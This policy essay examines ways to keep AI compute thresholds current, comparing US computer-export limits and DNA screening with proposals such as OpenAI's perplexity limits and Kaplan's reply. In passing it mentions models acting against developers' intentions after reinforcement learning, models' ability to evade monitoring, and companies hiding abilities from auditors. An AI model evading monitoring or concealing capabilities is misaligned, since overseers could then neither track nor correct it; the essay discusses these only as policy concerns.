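Only the legislature can change California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while the companies it covers can rewrite their own capability thresholds at any time. Governments that want to keep their thresholds current need a way to change them without passing a new law each time, and officials, companies and researchers have published several. Under any of these, someone still has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. The history of American limits on computer exports helps distinguish the reasons for raising a threshold from the reasons for lowering it.

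### Computer exports

The US government requires a licence to export powerful computers to some countries, and has long defined "powerful" with a number. In 1996 exporters needed a licence to sell a machine above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to military buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. President Clinton raised the limit to 6,500 in 1999, to 12,500 and then 28,000 in 2000, and to 85,000 in January 2001. A year later President Bush raised it to 190,000, 95 times the 1996 limit.

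Officials gave nearly the same justification each time, that ordinary commercial machines had reached the old limit or soon would, so licensing slowed American sales without keeping much from anyone. The machines had not become safer, since a 2,000-MTOPS computer could do the same weapons calculations in 2002 as in 1996.

GAO found in December 2000 that the controls were also ineffective because buyers could link several machines below the limit to get the performance of one above it. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure, and it has since raised the limit under that measure several times too.

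An official who raises a limit because defences have improved can drop the old safeguard and lose little. Raising a limit because it no longer stops anyone from getting what it restricts is a concession, since the danger remains and some other safeguard has to deal with it. Most of the increases in the computer limits were concessions. The case for lowering a limit is that less of whatever the rule counts now produces the same danger. GAO's finding was an example, and it was true in the same months that presidents were raising the computer limit.

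The DNA screening length fell from 200 nucleotides to 50 even though DNA orders were becoming more routine. The amount of work each check takes probably explains much of the difference from the computer rule. Officials had to consider each licence application, so keeping ordinary computers under the rule would have taken too much work. With DNA orders, software compares each order with a list, and an expert is needed only when something matches. If an AI threshold has to fall while the number of models grows, the duty it triggers needs to be similarly easy to carry out, such as a notification.

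### Reviews on fixed dates

Thresholds could be reviewed on a schedule, as California does each year with its AI definitions. The November 2026 DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the Commerce Department to review binding DNA rules every two years.

The DNA record favours dates, mainly because outsiders can see when somebody has missed one.

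The DNA record is less useful for deciding how long the interval should be, because AI moves much faster. The table compares the fall in gene prices from 2003 to 2017 with the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed AI ability, using the threefold and tenfold yearly rates from research on algorithmic efficiency.

| Time between reviews | Gene-length DNA price | Compute needed, slower rate | Compute needed, faster rate |
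| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.5 times lower | 3 times lower | 10 times lower |
| 2 years | 2.1 times lower | 9 times lower | 100 times lower |
| 4 years | 4.5 times lower | 81 times lower | 10,000 times lower |

A four-year interval is tolerable for DNA, but a compute threshold meant to mark a fixed ability would be 81 times too high after four years, even at the slower rate. Neither rate is certain to hold that long, so the last figure in the table is not a forecast. For compute, a year seems about the longest sensible interval between reviews, and California already has a yearly review.

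California's legislature can ignore its reviewers' recommendations, though. Other areas of law often address this problem with a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses unless legislators renew it. The DNA screening framework shows the risk of using one here. In 2025, President Trump's order suspended the framework before a replacement existed, and for 18 months researchers did not know which document applied to them. If nobody acts on a review, it would be safer for the threshold to tighten than to disappear.

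### A reduction scheduled in advance

HHS did something close to this in 2023, when it recommended a screening length of 200 nucleotides immediately and 50 within three years. The department had to settle the argument only once, and providers had time to adapt their software.

The 50-unit threshold was still a voluntary recommendation in October 2026, the planned date, and the binding version comes into full force a year later. The Trump administration replaced the Biden framework but kept its threshold of 50. An international standard had also adopted 50 by 2024, and keeping a number that companies had spent three years preparing for was probably easier than agreeing on a new one. NIST's monthly tests were still using 200-unit sequences in October 2026, so someone also has to build the tools on the same schedule as the threshold.

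None of the AI laws has such a schedule. One would be harder to write for AI, because specialists had a good idea of where the DNA screening length should end up, and nobody has a similar idea for compute. Suppose a law had set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for January 2026 and cut it threefold every year. By January 2029 the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^24. If the compute needed for the dangerous capability had fallen tenfold a year, the right threshold would be 10^23, so the law's would be 37 times too high. If it had fallen only twofold a year, the law's threshold would be about 3.4 times too low and would cover many models that nobody was worried about.

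Rates also change. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's prediction scores had begun to improve faster. An improvement of 0.05 used to take more than two years and now takes under four months. A schedule drafted in 2025 would have used the slow rate.

A schedule could still be useful as a default that officials correct each year. The legislature would set the direction and usual size of the yearly change, and an agency with current evidence could make the change larger or smaller within limits set by law.

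### Letting officials move the number or name a model

The European Commission can already do both under the AI Act, and HHS could have rewritten its DNA guidance at any time.

HHS went thirteen years without revising its screening guidance, which gives little support to the idea that delegation alone keeps a rule current. The DNA record gives more support to keeping a list separate from the rule around it, as the gene synthesis consortium does with the database it updates yearly and NIST will do with its list of sequences of concern. Naming a particular AI model is more like adding an entry to such a list than changing a screening length.

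A disclosure on 4 December 2026 makes the power to name models look more important. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports him as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less.

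If McCandlish's count matches the legal one, which also includes the compute used for any earlier model that a developer builds on, most of Anthropic's models this year are not frontier models under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic is probably covered anyway, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But a company that had never trained a model above the threshold could release one as capable as Anthropic's and have no obligations under those laws. State officials cannot extend the laws to cover it. European officials can extend theirs, and many such models would exceed Europe's threshold of 10^25 anyway. The forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 may also be too high, to the extent that they rely on the kind of outside estimates that McCandlish called too large.

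A legislature can keep some control over a power it delegates, as Congress did with the computer limits. It let the president raise them but required a report with reasons and a wait of 180 days, which it shortened to 60 in 2000. GAO judged the reasons for the January 2001 increase inadequate, but the increase went ahead. The arrangement worked well for letting the limits change, but much less well for making anyone think about the reasons.

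A new entry on a list of sequences applies to every later order, but naming a model that people can already download affects only its publisher. The Commission would therefore need to act before the release, when it knows least about the model.

### Replacing the number with a test

NIST has to verify screeners under the November 2026 policy, so the policy's requirement becomes stricter as NIST gets better at defeating them, without any change to the text. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to write tests against AI-designed sequences into law as well. Sentinel Bio wants 90 percent of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic trials by 2030.

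Tests also go out of date, as the consortium's did, but an agency with the staff and money can replace a test set without revising the policy.

The most discussed AI proposal of this kind is from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked other companies to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would promise not to cross each limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

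At each step in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is calculated from the probability p that it gave to the token that really did come next:

perplexity = exp(− average of log p)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. Its models' loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. The companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, and before reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

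On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built a broader proposal on this in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and a company would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal doesn't give a figure for that limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. OpenAI argues that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind, and says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

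Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that loosens only on proof of safety still restrains somebody, but it is a fair criticism of the current text. HHS's 2010 guidance had a number and a recommended procedure, and it was still easiest to follow for the companies that needed it least.

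#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures back to the first Claude, offered to work on shared measures, and raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the numbers.

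| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same thing, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". (The scores come from a competitor's version of the index, but the gap between o3 and the others is large.)

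Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks used in that training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

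Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a related proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a new model before using it for research that advances the state of the art.

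These measures would need upkeep as well, since models outgrow benchmarks and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on the method.

#### What perplexity would fix

One advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that it stays current as pretraining becomes more efficient. If better methods let a company reach a score of 0.85 with a tenth of the compute, a limit set at 0.85 still applies. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a much better measure than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

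But Mowshowitz also reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just past GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have done little to hold back GPT-5.2, despite the progress in between. Scores also depend on how a company splits text into tokens and which text it tests on, so scores from different companies are not yet comparable.

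Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fix the last problem fairly easily with a shared set of test texts. They take gaming more seriously, partly because it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its models on some task other than predicting the next token. They propose that auditors read the training code and data and try to draw out abilities that a company has hidden.

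They also point to an overhang, because companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using in full. If a company broke the rule, or somebody stole the methods, progress could jump most of the way back to its old path. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. They still favour the proposal as it stands, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the companies could amend a basic standard over time.

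The DNA record gives mixed support to that last argument. The gene synthesis consortium started with a basic protocol in 2009 and improved it, but the first revision came eight years later. A standard among AI companies would probably need a date for its first revision from the start.

NIST's job is also easier because it tests a safeguard and knows which sequences in its test are dangerous. A perplexity score describes the model that needs safeguards, and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score. OpenAI's demand that companies show their safeguards work is closer to NIST's approach, but it has no test set, and no agency has the task of building one.

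### Counting money instead

The $500 million revenue test in the three state laws keeps the expensive duties on rich companies as compute gets cheaper.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making models more capable, instead of the amount. Companies would log all the compute they use, sort it by purpose, and publish the totals. In their illustration, an unrestrained company uses 66 percent of its compute for this research, while a restrained one uses 20 percent for it and 51 percent to serve customers. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat simple logging, and estimate that extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent.

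A threshold set as a share of a company's compute does not go out of date when chips get cheaper, but it can still allow a lot of growth. If a company's compute rises fourfold in a year, 20 percent of the new total is more than 66 percent of the old one.

The closest parallel to a money test in the DNA record is the funding condition, which also works through people's money. Its weak point is small providers, which can sell the same stretch of DNA as big ones. A money test suits AI better, at least at first, because the newest dangers tend to appear at the richest developers. The test weakens as a capability spreads, because a company with little revenue can then reproduce what alarmed people two years earlier.

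### Guarding a later step

Once thousands of people can run a capable model on their own machines, no threshold on training can stop them. Governments can still control access to whatever an attacker needs next, which for biology is usually physical material.

GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces an open letter of 3 June organised by two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation. GEN's introduction says supporters of stronger screening range from the chief executives of the major AI laboratories to AI sceptics. The signers ask Congress to make screening mandatory for DNA providers and makers of synthesis machines, and to require records of every order. Records would let investigators trace a threat that had got past screening, including one assembled from pieces that looked harmless individually.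 The signers also think the prospect of being traced would deter some people.

The letter calls the evidence on present-day danger "genuinely mixed" and bases its case on the trend, since models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. It also notes that people have argued for screening for decades, whatever they think of AI. The duties do fall on another industry, as a cynic would point out, but a check on orders is worth having even if every AI company behaves well, because the companies' filters can fail and downloaded models have none that last.

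The signers wanted Congress to act "this session". Two bills were still pending in mid-November.

This option requires a later step. Biology has several, and Sentinel Bio is starting work on contract laboratories, automated laboratories, and materials such as live pathogens. It also wants better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. For hacking, the later step is the defender's own software and accounts. There may be no later step for a model that speeds up AI research inside the company that made it, which is one reason to keep thresholds for that ability even while relaxing others.

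OpenAI makes a related case for using the time before an ability spreads. It expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's most advanced models and become widely available. Brockman calls this interval a "defenders window", a limited period when the most advanced AI can help defenders prepare. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was an attempt to use such a window.

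The window is short, roughly six to seven months for hacking. That is long enough to find and fix many software flaws, but far too short for the process that produced American screening policy. Vaccines and hospital capacity also take years, so for biology, governments would have to prepare before they know which model will pose the danger.

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) plan for biology along these lines in the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*. They treat preventing attacks as one task among several, along with detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them, responding, and keeping the country working. They argue that cheaper DNA, AI and laboratory automation are putting abilities that once belonged to state programmes within reach of new groups. Better detection, unlike a screening rule, also helps against natural outbreaks, so the money is not wasted if the feared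 attack never comes.

Preparation is also easy to promise, which is a weakness when it is the answer to an out-of-date threshold. A government that raises a threshold because society will adapt should be able to name the defence that has improved. Nobody asked this of the presidents who raised the computer limits.

### How far the DNA record carries over

Sentinel Bio expects screening to teach people how to design safeguards for other powerful technologies, including how to check customers and test policy wording before it becomes regulation. These lessons are about institutions and probably carry over to AI. An agency that leaves a guidance document untouched for eight years because nobody complains would do the same with a compute threshold.

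AI differs from DNA synthesis in how much a late rule can still cover. A late DNA rule covers every order placed after it takes effect, so HHS could start again after losing thirteen years. Nobody can recall a model's files once the developer has published them. Copies don't wear out, and users don't need supplies from the maker, as they do with some synthesizers. A late threshold can't reach models that are already published, so delay does more harm with AI, and the case for acting on a suspicion is stronger.

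Screening also compares an order with known sequences. Specialists disagree about which borderline sequences belong on the list, but screening tools give almost identical results for regulated pathogens. AI models have general abilities, so the same model that helps a student understand a virus may help someone else misuse one, and no list of forbidden outputs covers everything a capable model can be asked to do. A company's filters on a closed model are the nearest equivalent to a screener, but they have to classify requests by meaning and intent, which is much harder than matching sequences.

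The compute needed for a given AI ability also falls much faster than gene prices did. At the tenfold yearly rate, it falls by as much in about 15 months as gene prices fell between 2010 and 2017. At the threefold rate, this takes a little over two and a half years. If a compute threshold lagged as long as DNA screening did, it would become meaningless.

AI regulators have the advantage of fewer companies to track. Some 340 companies worldwide make DNA or RNA to order, while only a few train the most capable AI models, on computing clusters that are hard to hide. These AI developers also test their models before release and already write their own thresholds. A government could get most of the current information it wanted from them, at least while the newest abilities still come from their models.

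### Is constant change too great a burden?

Developers have a fair complaint about nearly all of these methods. If the threshold changes every year, a company may plan a training run under one threshold and finish it under another. Small firms have no legal department to track the changes. It also becomes harder to punish a company fairly for breaking a rule that was different when it made its decision.

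The DNA record suggests that sudden changes do more damage than ones announced in advance. HHS announced the move from 200 nucleotides to 50 three years ahead, and providers worried mainly about the cost of false alarms. The sudden suspension of a framework, with nothing in its place, left researchers confused. Computer exporters faced five new limits between July 1999 and January 2002, but each one relaxed their duties, so their experience provides little evidence of how they would have reacted to five tighter limits.

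A government can publish each new threshold a year ahead and keep applying the old one to training runs that began under it. Tax thresholds change every year in many countries, often by formula, and people cope because they know when to expect the new figures. Most of the burden comes from the duties that a threshold triggers. A company newly above the line loses an afternoon if it has to send the government a form, but it has a legitimate complaint if it needs an independent audit, so the legislature should move audit thresholds less often or tie them to revenue.

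Frequent revision also gives companies more chances to lobby, and this objection is harder to answer. Anthropic's policy went through both kinds of change within a single year, and some of the changes were convenient for the company. A formula or a schedule leaves less to argue over each time than an open-ended review, though it will sometimes produce the wrong number. An official with discretion would sometimes choose the wrong number too, because estimates of AI progress vary so widely.
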